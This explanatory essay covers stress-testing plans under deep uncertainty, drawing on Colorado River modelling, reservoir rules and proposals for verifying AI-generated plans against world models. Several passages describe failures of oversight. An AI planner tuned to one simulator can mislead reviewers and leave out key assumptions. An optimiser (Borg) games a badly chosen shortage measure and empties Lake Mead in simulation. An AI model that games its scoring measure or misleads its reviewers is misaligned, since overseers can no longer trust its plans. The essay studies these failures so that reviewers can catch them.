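The Bureau of Reclamation tried a set of climate models for the Colorado River. In one set of projections, future flows ranged from less than 5 million to more than 45 million acre-feet a year, according to Jenkins (2025), in *As #ColoradoRiver negotiations near a critical deadline*. The high end is twice the flow of 1983, when a flood nearly destroyed Glen Canyon Dam. The projections also did not match the decline that the bureau's staff were observing. A plan based on the middle of that range would have assumed about twice as much water as the river has carried in the past decade. In 2009 a climate modeller warned one of the bureau's team that global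 climate models were research tools and had not been designed to supply probabilities for decisions.

The bureau stopped relying on the climate models for long-term probabilities and instead uses a wide range of river flows in its stress tests. In XLRM terms, this moves the climate from R to X. The reservoir equation works the same way whatever made the river low, so the analysts no longer have to decide which climate model is right. This works because no plan for operating a dam changes the snowfall. The city cannot treat the aquifer's gain as an outside condition, because its plan may alter that gain.

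Adding models also helps less than it seems to, because models have ancestors. Climate modelling groups have borrowed code from one another for decades, and they read the same journals and check their work against the same observations. Suppose that *n* models have errors of the same typical size, and that the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. Their average is then only as accurate as the average of

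*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent models. If ρ is 0.5, twenty models are worth 1.9 independent ones, and no number of further models would be worth more than two. In practice nobody knows ρ for conditions that have not yet occurred. A set of five models that include different mechanisms may therefore be more useful than fifty versions of the same one.

### Unknown unknowns

Sometimes nobody involved has imagined the missing mechanism. Analysts can add a rare but known event, such as a dam failure, to the ensemble once someone names it. But they cannot give a range of values to a mechanism nobody has thought of, or estimate how many such mechanisms the ensemble leaves out.

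Elder and colleagues note that solar power was largely absent from energy projections at the turn of the century and is now central to planning. More runs of those early models would not have corrected the omission. Elder and colleagues add that several hundred runs can give a false impression of completeness, because the most influential uncertainties may be impossible to express as model inputs. They recommend that analysts at least describe these uncertainties in words and weaken their conclusions accordingly.

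Planners can prepare for some surprises by testing plans against consequences instead of causes. Electricity grid operators commonly require the system to keep working after the loss of any single large component, whatever the cause. The city could likewise test every plan against losing any one water source for a year. The test would cover sabotage, a chemical spill and causes that nobody has thought of, if they remove a single source. It would not cover a surprise that makes all the sources fail together.

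People can also watch for signs that the simulator is wrong. Ammann lists software that checks whether new observations are consistent with the mathematical model among the tools that ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme wants to develop. If the city adopted the lawn plan using Model A, which predicts a steady aquifer, and the wells then fell by 2 units a year, the readings would be about 6 units below the prediction after three years. If well readings are accurate to within 3 units, that gap is large enough to alert the city while it still has 17 years of water left. However, the city could not tell from the gap alone what caused it.

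### Established models and learned ones

Testing an AI-generated plan requires a simulator. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) ranks the possible sources by how much safety each would provide. At the lowest level, there is no explicit model, and assumptions about the world are hidden in the AI system's training. The next level is a learned simulator that nobody can read. Above that are causal models that human experts have fully checked, possibly after an AI system wrote them, followed by models proved to be consistent with the laws of physics. At the highest level, a plan meets its requirements in every possible world, so it needs no model. Under this ranking, a test can mix levels, with strict models of machinery and looser ones of society.

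Established models in fields such as water and energy are the only source that planners can use widely today. The bureau has developed its Colorado River model with the University of Colorado since the mid-1990s, and seven states with opposing interests have had good reason to look for faults in it. Few new simulators will be checked as thoroughly. But this checking covers only the kinds of plans people have already proposed. Elder and colleagues point out that hydrogen, biofuels and carbon capture feature prominently in modelled plans for cutting emissions, although their adoption depends on land, infrastructure and public acceptance, which the models represent only in part. An AI system that combines measures in unfamiliar ways is likely to rely on parts of the model that nobody has had reason to check.

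A learned world model is a program, usually a neural network, trained on records to predict what will follow an action. Developers use such models mainly for games, robots and self-driving cars. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews the safety research on them and concludes that accurate prediction does not by itself make decisions safe. A model that generates realistic video may still get the physics wrong. A model trained to predict success at a task can also discard information that matters only for safety.

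In the city's case, a network trained to predict water bills and shortages might ignore the level of the aquifer, because the level never affected either in the recorded years. The builders of a physics-based simulator can state the conditions under which its equations hold. Wang and colleagues note that a learned simulator depends instead on its training data and on how well it generalises. It is therefore least reliable for unprecedented plans, which most need testing. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI systems build a symbolic model alongside the learned one, so that people can measure the error between them and prove things about the result. This is a research agenda, not yet a tool planners could use.

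### Simulated people

The lawn plan also depends on how many residents accept the payment. Researchers have begun to simulate people by giving a language model a description of a person and asking what that person would do. A council could put its offer to 10,000 simulated residents in an afternoon, but recent comparisons between simulated and real people show several reasons to distrust the results.

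*Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (Bian, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that language models portray idealised people, who behave in socially approved ways and vary less than real people. This error is dangerous when testing a public plan because it usually makes the plan look better than it is. If 30 percent of simulated residents accept the payment but only 15 percent of real ones do, a plan that needs 20 percent will pass its test and fail in the city.

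Matching totals is not enough to make a simulator trustworthy either. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compared language-model agents with people in repeated games where networked players choose whether to cooperate. The agents could resemble people as a group without resembling them individually. As with Models A and B, a simulated population may match the overall level of cooperation for the wrong reasons, so a new policy that changes people's reasons could produce a different result in the real population than in the simulated one.

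Publicity campaigns are a further difficulty because they work by changing what people believe. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) tested models against participants recruited online and reached the conclusion in its title. *This human study did not involve human subjects*, a 2026 review of how researchers validate such simulations, describes checks ranging from informal comparison to matching average prices and price sensitivity in surveys. These checks show whether a model can reproduce answers to questions that researchers have already asked people. They may overstate even that ability, since the published answers may have leaked into the model's training data. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) cites a dispute about whether anyone can distinguish social conventions that emerge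 among LLM agents from the effects of such leakage.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests avoiding the prediction altogether. It expresses doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate, and proposes instead to specify a set of possible behaviours and require the plan to be safe under all of them. The city did much the same when it let acceptance range from 5 to 40 percent. The drawback is that if the set includes a public that refuses to cooperate, no plan that needs cooperation can pass. Simulated residents may be more useful for suggesting objections that the council has overlooked, which it can then put to real residents.

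### World models that people review like code

In 2022, Dalrymple proposed a way to obtain a simulator in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. AI systems he calls modellers would write formal models of the world from scientific data. People would review the models much as programmers review each other's code, and comment in ordinary language. A version-control system would record every change, who approved it, and where reviewers deferred to one another or agreed to disagree. Some of the AI systems would look for sequences of events that the current model permits but people would find very surprising, since these often point to a mistake.

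He supported the comparison with Google's codebase, writing that at least three people have reviewed each of its several billion lines. He also warned that when reviewers read an AI system's summary of a model, that does not mean they understand the model. In 2024 he added a note that later work had made much of the draft out of date, but the division between AI modellers and human reviewers remains.

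Kolly and Segerie (2023), in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, explain how the approach would handle scientific disagreement. The modellers would keep a collection of rival models, *M*, and judge each plan π by its expected result in the model where it does worst:

min over *m* in *M* of E*ₘ*[*u*(π)].

The lawn plan would fail if the collection included both Model A and Model B. But the method applies Wald's rule to models, so a single absurd model could decide the result, and reviewers would have to judge which models to include. Kolly and Segerie concede that the method does not solve unknown unknowns. They also expect many experts to have trouble reading the models, because very few people understand the mathematics behind this kind of worst-case reasoning.

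Code reviewers can see a wrong line more easily than a missing one. Every line of Model A is reasonable, and it runs without surprises. This weakness of code review is more serious for a simulator than for ordinary software, where users usually run into the mistakes that reviewers miss and report them. Nobody will run into the mistake in a 30-year water model until water levels in the wells start to fall.

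In *Alignment with Awakening*, a July 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple said that people often misunderstand what he means by a world model. He means a body of scientific assumptions from which an AI system could prove limits, for example that the probability of three hurricanes at once is below 1 percent. It would not play out the future as a simulator does. He thinks the scientific community as a whole could just about understand these assumptions, and he imagines thousands or even hundreds of thousands of scientists auditing them with AI assistance. He is optimistic because the best scientific theories are short and because physics is well tested at the scale of power grids and factories.

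That argument is good when applied to power grids but much weaker when applied to residents' decisions about their lawns, since nobody has found a short law that governs those. A common objection is that the world is too complex to model well enough. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* replies first that a guarantee can allow for errors in the model. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan proved safe for *n* steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of 0.1 percent a month, a 30-year guarantee would mean a probability of at least about 70 percent that the plan is safe. But someone has to estimate ε, and when the model omits a mechanism, that estimate is only a guess.

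The paper's second reply is that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably must have an accurate model, so accurate models must be possible. Even if so, this may not help the reviewers, because the accurate model could exist only inside the planner, in a form nobody can read. The third reply is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them visible. This is the strongest of the three replies, though it covers only the assumptions that someone wrote down.

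So far there is little to test these arguments on. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that formally guaranteed world models "remain challenging to construct". ARIA has committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI. Azimuth's *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), a blog post from a meeting in Edinburgh, says that many of the programme's theory teams were designing separate mathematical languages for describing the world, and that merging these would have been a huge job. Ammann reports that when the programme changed course, it also moved £18 million from training specialised AI systems to building general tools for modelling and proof.

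Ammann now directs the programme, which ends in late 2027, and Dalrymple advises it. Its *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight new projects, all in cybersecurity. An earlier project on drug supply chains seems closer to plan testing. Its team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of the supply chains. In the July interview, Dalrymple said that the work on world models was still almost entirely theory, with nothing yet for outsiders to try, and that he expected some useful tools by the end of 2027. He no longer expects governments to coordinate on the safe use of AI, which his original plan required. A city that needs to test a plan in 2026 will have to use an established model, or have an AI system write one and then check it by hand.

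### When the planner and the simulator share mistakes

Whatever its source, a simulator is a better test if its errors are unrelated to the planner's, as is true of AI critics for the same reason. A planner that learned about aquifers by running the simulator will miss whatever the simulator omits, and testing its plans in that simulator won't reveal the omission.

The planner may mislead reviewers without intending to. It may have run the simulator millions of times, while the reviewers have run it only a few hundred. It has learned which actions produce good results in the simulator, but not which of those results would also occur in the city. A planner that learned from Model A would treat lawn watering as pure waste and would in good faith recommend replacing the lawns. If reviewers asked it to list its assumptions, it might not mention the aquifer, because nothing in Model A connects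 lawns to groundwater. Rewarding the planner for high scores in the simulator would make the problem worse, but the problem exists even without that reward.

Wang and colleagues similarly argue that a learned model used to evaluate an AI system provides weaker evidence if it is not independent of that system, since the two can fail together if they share data or internal components. Reviewers can keep the final test simulator away from the planner, but this can be difficult because a city may have only one good model of its river, and the planner may have been trained on that model's published documentation.

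Reviewers have several ways to look for shared mistakes, each with its own blind spot.

| Check | What the city would do | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Replay past events | Compare the models with well readings from a year when the city banned lawn watering | Mechanisms that no past event has set off |
| Use separate teams | Have a second group build a simulator from the original records without seeing the first | Errors that both groups took from the same data or textbooks |
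| Search for disagreement | Look for the plans on which the models' results differ most | Mechanisms missing from every model |
| Ask for an explanation | Have an engineer judge why the plan should work, without using the simulator | Explanations that are plausible but incomplete |
| Run a small trial | Replace the lawns on a few streets and measure the groundwater | Effects that appear only at full scale or after many years |

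A replay is informative only if the past event resembles the plan. The steady years cannot distinguish Model A from Model B, but a one-year ban on lawn watering could. Pumping would fall to 10 units, so the aquifer would gain 10 units in Model A and only 6 in Model B. If the city has never had such a ban, a perfect match with 30 years of records would not show whether a model handles lawn watering correctly. A simulator written by an AI system needs extra care, because the system may have known how the past event turned out and adjusted the program to fit.

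Separate teams are becoming easier to arrange, since language models can already draft a simulator in a few exchanges, though with errors that people must find. However, two drafts from the same language model are not independent. It would be better for people with different training, such as a hydrologist and an economist, to write at least one of the models, because they are more likely to include different mechanisms.

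To find where the models disagree, analysts use an optimiser to search plans and futures for the largest gap between the highest and lowest scores that the models give the same plan in the same future. In the city's case, the optimiser would soon find plans that replace lawns and send the saved water elsewhere. The council would then know to pay for a study of lawn water first. Analysts can also compare the gap for the AI system's plan with the gaps for plans that people wrote. A much larger gap for the AI system's plan suggests that it depends on the peculiarities of one model.

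Elder and colleagues favour checking a model's result by looking for an explanation of it. They ask modellers to try to show that the result comes from a bug, their choice of data, the way they represented the system, or something in the program that has no counterpart in the world, and then to look for a different explanation. In one of their examples, a model of a future power system combined nuclear reactors with heat storage. The explanation is that the plant can store heat around midday, when solar power is cheap, and use a larger turbine to generate more electricity when demand is high, so the system needs fewer batteries. An engineer can judge this explanation without trusting the model. An AI system's plan may have no explanation that short, and reviewers would then have to rely more on the other checks.

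A trial is the only check in the table that produces new facts about the city. Replacing the lawns on a few streets would let hydrologists measure how much water had been reaching the aquifer, and the council could compare the result with the 27 percent at which the plan fails. Water can take years to move through the soil, so the council would need to wait for the measurements before promising the saved water to new houses.

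## Rare catastrophes in a limited set of futures

Reviewers who treat a pass as evidence of safety rely on the third of the six premises, that the ensemble includes the futures that would ruin the plan. Most ensembles contain a few hundred or a few thousand futures. A rare disaster may not appear in any of them, or may appear once and barely change the plan's score.

### How many futures a rare event requires

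Suppose analysts draw futures at random, and a proportion *p* of all possible futures contain an event that would ruin the plan. The chance that *n* draws include no such future is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a one-in-a-thousand event and 400 futures, this is 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or about 67 percent, so two tests out of three would miss the event. For a 95 percent chance of including it at least once, analysts need

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999,

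or about 3,000 futures. As a rule of thumb, they need 3/*p*. The same arithmetic limits what a perfect score can show. If a plan survives all 400 random futures, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.75 percent at the usual 95 percent level of confidence.

These figures refer to events that are rare per future, not per year. A flood with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year has a 3.3 percent chance of occurring in 34 years, so about 13 of 400 such futures would include one. Dam engineers have to consider much rarer floods. The Bureau of Reclamation (2020) worked with scientists at the National Center for Atmospheric Research on flood models for return intervals of up to 100,000 years. A random draw of 400 34-year futures would miss a 100,000-year flood 87 percent of the time.

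Combinations are harder to catch, as with the three factors in the Latin hypercube example. Three independent one-in-ten conditions coincide in only one future in a thousand, and adding a fourth raises the number of futures needed from 3,000 to 30,000. But bad conditions often occur together, since a drought can also bring heat, fires and higher demand. If the first condition raised the chance of each of the other two to 50 percent, all three would coincide in 2.5 percent of futures, or ten out of 400. Sampling each factor separately would still produce an average of only 0.4 such futures out of 400.

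One example is also too few for scenario discovery. An algorithm cannot identify from a single failure which of a dozen unusual conditions caused it. Analysts would need about 20,000 randomly sampled futures to collect 20 examples of a one-in-a-thousand event.

### Scores that hide ruin

Even when the ensemble includes a disaster, the usual satisficing score may not reveal it, because the score doesn't measure how badly a plan fails. One ruinous run among 400 lowers the score by a quarter of a percentage point, the same as a run that narrowly misses the target.

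Suppose one plan for the city meets its goals in 380 of 400 futures and narrowly misses them in the other 20. A second plan meets them in 384, narrowly misses them in 14, and leaves the city with no water at all in two. The first plan scores 95 percent and the second 96, so a council that saw only the scores would choose the second. Ranking plans by their worst result would avoid this, but it would ignore everything else about them.

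A separate limit for ruin is better. The city could first reject any plan that leaves it without water in a future the council considers plausible, then rank the remaining plans by how often they meet the ordinary goals. Analysts would describe each ruinous run individually instead of counting it in a percentage.

The Bureau of Reclamation did part of this in its final statement on the Colorado River. One of its five headline measures covers the very large cuts that become unavoidable when Lake Mead approaches "dead pool", the level of 895 feet below which water can no longer pass through Hoover Dam. But the measure is the percentage of years in which a plan avoids such cuts, so one disastrous year in 400 ten-year futures changes it by only 0.025 percentage points.

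A strict limit may also rule out every plan. In futures where the Colorado River averages less than 10 million acre-feet a year, Lake Mead is below 975 feet in 49 to 59 percent of months even under the three most protective plans. If every plan fails in the worst futures, analysts can report the mildest conditions under which each one fails, and the government can prepare an emergency response for them.

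### Building the Colorado River ensemble

The Bureau of Reclamation's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) explains how the bureau's analysts assembled 400 river flow sequences from five sources. They did not draw the flows at random, so the 67 percent figure does not apply to the bureau's tests.

| Source | Sequences used | How researchers made them |
|---|---|---|
| Stress Test | 36 of 36 | Replayed the flows of 1988–2023 from different starting years |
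| CMIP5-LOCA | 64 of 64 | Ran climate projections through a model of the river basin |
| Drying with Variability | 100 of 100 | Reordered past flows, then added a downward trend and larger swings |
| Paleo Drought Resampled | 50 of 100 | Shuffled the estimated flows of a drought from 1576 to 1600 |
| CMIP3 Paleo-Conditioned | 150 of 5,600 | Arranged flows from older climate projections in the wet and dry patterns of the distant past |

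The first three sources supplied 200 sequences. To choose 200 more from the last two, the analysts used the Kennard-Stone algorithm, which fills gaps by repeatedly adding the candidate least like anything already chosen. If *S* is the set chosen so far and *d* is a measure of difference, the next sequence is the candidate *x* with the largest value of

min over *s* in *S* of *d*(*x*, *s*).

For example, suppose the chosen sequences have average flows of 11, 13 and 14 million acre-feet, and the candidates average 9, 12 and 17. The candidates' distances from the nearest chosen sequence are 2, 1 and 3, so the algorithm adds the sequence averaging 17 first, then the one averaging 9. The bureau compared sequences on 13 statistics instead of one, including the driest single year and the wettest 20 years. It used Mahalanobis distance, which avoids double-counting statistics that usually rise and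 fall together.

In at least half of the resulting sequences, the worst dry spells lasting 2 to 20 years are drier than any since 1906. About a quarter include a year drier than the driest on record. Random draws from the historical record would have produced far fewer such droughts, so the test is much better at exposing plans that fail in a long drought.

The example also shows that Kennard-Stone tends to select extremes, including erroneous ones, so the analysts removed 996 of the 5,600 candidates as too wet before choosing the last 150 sequences. They dropped any sequence that reached 26.45 million acre-feet in one year, or averaged at least 26.11 million over two years, 24.61 million over five, or 16.47 million over the 30 years from 2027. These limits were the highest values in three of the other sources. The bureau doubted the high flows and did not want them to make the ensemble wetter.

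That was reasonable for testing protection against drought, because every plan would have done well in very wet futures and scored higher overall. It is less reassuring about floods, because the Bureau of Reclamation also has goals that plans can fail to meet in wet conditions, such as avoiding use of the Glen Canyon Dam spillway. The ensemble still includes some very wet futures, mostly from the CMIP5-LOCA projections, which the analysts did not filter. But in 75 to more than 90 percent of the sequences, depending on the length of the wet spell, the wettest period is below the historical maximum.

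The filter also removed whole sequences, so it would have dropped a candidate with one year of 27 million acre-feet even if the other 29 years included a severe drought. Some of the 996 removed sequences may therefore have shown how a plan performs when a flood follows a drought, or the reverse. The bureau could run the five draft plans through all the removed sequences from one starting level and report the results separately. That would take 4,980 runs, fewer than the 6,000 it made for the draft.

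The draft's 1,200 futures contained no further droughts, because they were these 400 sequences run from three starting reservoir levels. According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *CRSS Initial Conditions* (2026), those levels came from projections made in November 2024. A year later, the highest level for Lake Powell was above all the new projections for the end of 2026, so a third of the futures began with more water than any of them showed. The lowest was 3,511 feet, but the new projections went down to 3,490 feet, so the draft did not test the worst starting point the bureau projected.

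### Searching for the futures that ruin a plan

Analysts who want to find rare failures can look for them deliberately instead of waiting for one to turn up. With importance sampling, they draw dangerous conditions more often than they expect them to occur, then give each result less weight to compensate. If *p*(*x*) is the probability of future *x* and *q*(*x*) is the rate at which they actually draw it, they estimate the chance of ruin as

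(1/*n*) Σ *p*(*x*ᵢ)/*q*(*x*ᵢ),

adding up only the futures in which the plan is ruined.

In the example of three one-in-ten conditions, analysts could draw each condition half the time. About 50 of 400 futures would then contain all three, instead of 0.4 on average. Each would have a weight of (0.1/0.5)³, or 0.008, so the estimate would be 50 × 0.008/400, which is the correct one in a thousand. Ordinary sampling would need about 57,000 futures to be as precise. Under deep uncertainty there is no agreed *p*(*x*), so analysts cannot calculate the weights. They can still oversample the dangerous conditions and study the failures, as long as they do not report the share of failures as a probability. But they have to know roughly which conditions are dangerous, because if they guess wrong, they will have fewer runs in the region that matters.

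Optimisation does not require that guess. An algorithm varies the future, keeps the changes that hurt the plan, and continues until it cannot make the result worse. Robalino and Lempert's search for exceptions to their carbon tax findings worked in a similar way. Searching simply for the worst future often gives an uninformative answer, such as the driest river the settings allow. It is usually more useful to search for the mildest future in which the plan fails.

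Suppose the city's reservoir holds 60 units, and use and evaporation together take 20 units a year, which inflow normally replaces. Three years without any inflow would empty it, but few people would find that believable. An algorithm set to keep the worst year as mild as possible would make the drought longer instead. Twelve years of inflow 25 percent below normal would also empty the reservoir, because it would lose 5 units a year. An ensemble in which no drought lasts more than six years would not include this drought.

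Adaptive stress testing extends the search to events that unfold over time. At each step of the simulation, a learning algorithm chooses a disturbance based on how the system responded to the previous ones. Its reward rises when it causes a failure and falls when it uses improbable disturbances. In effect, it searches for the most likely route to failure, which is the sequence *w*₁, …, *w*ₜ that ends in failure and has the largest total of log *p*(*w*).

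Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and other researchers developed the method to test ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of impending collisions. In simulation they found encounters in which two aircraft came dangerously close even though the system was working. Researchers later applied the method to a simulated self-driving car approaching a crosswalk. The algorithm controlled the pedestrians' movements and the errors in the car's sensors, and found combinations that led to a collision.

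A search of this kind could expose failures that depend on the order of wet and dry years. The Supply Driven plan sets each year's release at 65 percent of the previous three years' average flow. If three years at 16 million acre-feet precede three years at 8 million, the plan requires releases of 10.4, 8.7 and 6.9 million acre-feet in the dry years. Those releases total 26 million acre-feet, more than the 24 million that would flow naturally in those years, even before upstream users take their share.

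Red teams use people for the same purpose. In Millennium Challenge 2002, a large American military exercise, the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper commanded the opposing force. He sent orders by motorcycle courier to avoid electronic eavesdropping, then attacked with missiles and small boats and sank 16 American ships in the simulation. The organisers restored the ships and restricted what he could do next. A red team can find a failure that the plan's designers did not expect, but the finding is of little use if the people in charge can disallow it afterwards.

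All these searches change what happens to a plan. Ross (2026), in *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes*, also varied the assumed links between causes and effects. Ross simulated a transition to cleaner energy using 15 factors and a table of scores for how strongly each factor influences the others. Simulated panels of AI experts supplied the scores. Ross did 500 runs of each of four types: one with an unusually large shock in 2030, one with alternative versions of the table and shocks of different sizes, one with uncertain scores redrawn in every period, and one with ordinary random shocks.

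When the scores were uncertain, 14 runs (2.8 percent) ended in high emissions, compared with almost none of the runs of other types. Analysts who had tested only shocks could easily have concluded that this outcome was impossible. The result is more an illustration than a measurement, because many of the settings were arbitrary and each type of run differed from the others in several ways. Ross does not treat the 2.8 percent as a probability.

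### Deciding which disasters count

A search can find only scenarios that the simulator can represent. Ross acknowledges that the study leaves missing factors unexplored, and an algorithm that can vary only river flow will never find an earthquake or a mechanism missing from the model. Within those limits, the search will nearly always find something that ruins the plan, such as ten years without snow, which no plan for the Colorado River would survive. Someone has to decide which of these disasters are plausible enough to influence the choice of plan.

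Analysts make such decisions whenever they set a range. *Approach for constructing climate scenarios* (2015), written for a study of water availability in Colorado, describes how earlier teams chose five climate projections from a set of 112. They aimed to cover 80 percent of the range of projected changes in runoff, leaving out the most extreme fifth. When they chose, they lacked the information to check whether the five projections covered that range. A plan could therefore pass in all five but fail in the driest of the 112.

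Calling a future too implausible to test means judging its probability low enough to ignore. Critics can correctly object that robust methods therefore still depend on estimates their proponents said they could do without. The methods are still useful, because people who cannot agree whether a drought has a 2 or a 10 percent chance may still agree that it belongs in the test. They can also include any future that one party takes seriously, which does little harm unless they rank plans by their worst result.

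Historical records are little help in estimating the chance of such events, as with rare floods on the Thames. An event would probably be absent from 120 years of records whether its yearly chance was one in 500 or one in 5,000. Older evidence can sometimes show that an event is physically possible, as reconstructions of the river's past do for a drought like the one from 1576 to 1600.

Where no such evidence exists, the parties can again use a threshold probability. A backup supply that costs $20 million and would prevent a $5 billion loss is worth buying on average if the chance of needing it exceeds 0.4 percent, though some people will refuse to put a price on a city without water. The analysts should at least publish the futures they excluded and their reasons, so that anyone who finds one plausible can test the plan against it.

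## Plans tuned to pass the tests

The kind of algorithm that searches for dangerous futures can also search for high-scoring plans, but some of those scores are misleading. In 2016 the Bureau of Reclamation's modelling team began experimenting with Borg, an evolutionary search algorithm from Penn State, and the bureau's model of the Colorado River. In one test, the team had Borg minimise how often water shortages occurred in a 30-year run. Borg produced a rule that put off cuts for as many years as possible. In the simulation, Lake Mead then fell so low that no water could leave it, and Arizona, California and Nevada lost 6 million acre-feet at once, about as much as they take from the river in a year.

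The team noticed because it looked at what the rules did as well as how they scored. Alan Butler, one of the team's leaders, told Matt Jenkins of the Water Education Foundation that Borg found many solutions that were perhaps optimal on one measure but absurd to anyone who examined them.

Borg also produced some good rules. In 2017 two University of Colorado researchers and a graduate student used it to find rules for operating Lake Mead that outperformed those the states had negotiated for 2007. But the bureau and the water managers ended up using Borg to test their own strategies. Rebecca Smith, another of the bureau's modellers, compared its results to a dartboard, because managers could see where their plans landed and how much better they might do.

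The rule that emptied Lake Mead scored well because the measure was badly chosen. If analysts count only the number of shortages, one cut of 6 million acre-feet looks better than 30 yearly cuts of 200,000, although the total is the same. A second measure, such as the largest cut in any year, would expose the problem. Testing the rule in new futures would not, because shortages would be rare there too.

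Overfitting is a different fault, and it can occur even when the measure is sound. The search fits the plan to chance details of the futures it used, such as the order of wet and dry years, so the plan does worse when those details change.

| What the plan exploits | Its score in new futures | How reviewers can find out |
|---|---|---|
| A badly chosen measure | Stays high | Look at the results on other measures |
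| Accidents in the futures used for the search | Falls | Test the plan in futures the search did not use |
| An error in the simulator | Stays high | Use a second simulator or a small trial |

### How luck selects a plan

A plan can be overfitted even if nobody adjusts it. Suppose an AI system proposes 10,000 plans for the city, each of which would succeed in 80 percent of all possible futures. Analysts score every plan in 400 futures drawn at random. The standard error of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2/400), or 2 percentage points, so most plans score between 76 and 84 percent. But if the errors are independent, the best of the 10,000 will score about 87 percent. If the analysts test that plan in 400 new futures, they should expect it to score 80 percent, like any other plan.

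A plan that really is better can also be missed by chance. If one of the 10,000 plans would truly succeed in 85 percent of futures, it would score highest only about one time in ten.

Real tests usually involve less luck than this, because similar plans facing the same futures tend to fail together. If the errors of any two plans had a correlation of 0.9, the best score would be only about 82 percent. Increasing the number of independent plans from 10,000 to a million would raise the best score only from 87 to about 89 percent. Adding futures has a larger effect, and testing the 10,000 plans on 1,600 futures would lower the best score to about 84 percent. *Balancing exploration, uncertainty and computational demands* describes the same choice in the design of reservoir rules, where larger ensembles give more reliable scores but take more computing.

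### A guarantee for optimised plans

Control engineers have worked out how badly an optimised plan can disappoint under certain strict conditions. In their "scenario approach", where a scenario means a single future, an analyst draws *N* futures at random and finds the best plan that meets a requirement in all of them. Suppose the plan consists of *d* adjustable numbers. Marco Campi and Simone Garatti proved in 2008 that, for convex problems, the chance that the plan violates the requirement in more than a share *e* of all possible futures is at most

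Σ C(*N*, *i*) *e*ⁱ (1 − *e*)^(*N*−*i*), summed from *i* = 0 to *d* − 1,

where C(*N*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* things from *N*. Roughly speaking, a problem is convex if any blend of two acceptable plans is also acceptable.

When a search sets a plan's ten adjustable numbers so that it passes all 400 random futures, the chance that the plan fails in more than 5 percent of all futures is at most 0.4 percent. At the usual 95 percent level of confidence, its failure rate is below 3.9 percent. The limit in the previous section was 0.75 percent, for a plan that passed 400 random futures without being tuned to them. A perfect score is therefore weaker evidence for the tuned plan, whose limit is about five times higher.

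With 100 adjustable numbers, the limit rises to about 29 percent. With more than 400, the formula gives 100 percent whatever the value of *e*, so it guarantees nothing. This matters for AI planners because a plan that is a neural network may have thousands of adjustable numbers. Analysts can also use the formula to decide how many futures they need, as *Randomized Solutions to Convex Programs with Multiple Chance Constraints* (2012) discusses. They would need about 1,570 futures to bring the limit for ten adjustable numbers down to 1 percent.

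Real planning violates most of the conditions set out in *Sequential Randomized Algorithms for Convex Optimization in the Presence of Uncertainty* (2013). The futures must be independent draws from a single distribution, but the Bureau of Reclamation chose many of its 400 river flow sequences to fill gaps, and nobody knows the distribution from which the real future will come. At least one plan must also meet the requirement in every future drawn, but no plan for the Colorado River kept Lake Powell above 3,500 feet in all 400.

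A planning problem is no longer convex once it includes a decision about whether to build something. A large reservoir might meet the city's needs, and so might a large recycling plant, but a half-size version of each might together cost more than either and supply too little. *Performance Bounds for the Scenario Approach* (2013) extends the guarantee to one class of non-convex problems, and *A Posteriori Probabilistic Bounds of Convex Scenario Programs with Validation Tests* (2019) combines the guarantee with separate tests of the finished plan.

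Those separate tests are useful even without the guarantee. If the planner finishes the plan before anyone draws the test futures, the score is a fair estimate of how often the plan would succeed in futures of that kind, no matter how complicated the plan is or how many others the search rejected.

### Reservoir rules in years they were not trained on

In *Variability, Attributes, and Drivers of Optimal Forecast-Informed Reservoir Operating Policies*, Taylor, Brodeur and colleagues (2024) showed how an optimised rule can fail a test of this kind while its average performance hardly changes. They studied 14 California reservoirs whose operators leave space empty in winter to catch floods. With good inflow forecasts, operators could keep more water and release it only when a flood was coming. The researchers used a search algorithm to set three numbers for each reservoir, rewarding high average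 storage and heavily penalising any day on which releases exceeded the safe limit.

The rules found using all the data from 2013 to 2023 stored more water than current practice, by an average of 8.1 percent of capacity, and never exceeded the limit on releases. The search was then repeated, leaving out one year at a time, and each set of rules was tested on the missing year. Average storage was usually within 1 or 2 percent of its earlier level. But releases exceeded the limit on 20 days at three reservoirs: 12 at Pine Flat and seven at Pardee, all in 2017, and one at Exchequer in 2023.

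The rules failed only when several floods arrived in quick succession and the reservoir was nearly full before the last one. The search had selected the most aggressive settings that were safe in the years it used. Those years did not include 2017, so the settings left too little room for floods like that year's. Anyone comparing only average storage would have concluded that the rules worked almost as well in years the search had not used.

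To fix this, Taylor and colleagues used inflow records from 1994 to 2013, which the original search had not used. They couldn't train the rules on those years because forecasts were not available for all the reservoirs, but the records did show how large the floods had been. They limited the extra storage at each reservoir according to how much larger the earlier floods were than those in the training years. With this limit, no reservoir exceeded its safe release in the omitted years, and average storage fell by only 4 percent.

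Other researchers have changed how they choose the rules. *Bootstrap Aggregation and Cross-Validation Methods to Reduce Overfitting* describes experiments at Folsom Reservoir, also in California, where rules had become fitted to the sequence of floods and droughts in the training data. Cross-validation selects rules by their results on data withheld from the search. Bootstrap aggregation, or bagging, trains several rules on different resampled histories and combines their decisions. Cross-validation, together with some ways of combining rules, improved water supply and flood protection on new sequences for the same amount of computing.

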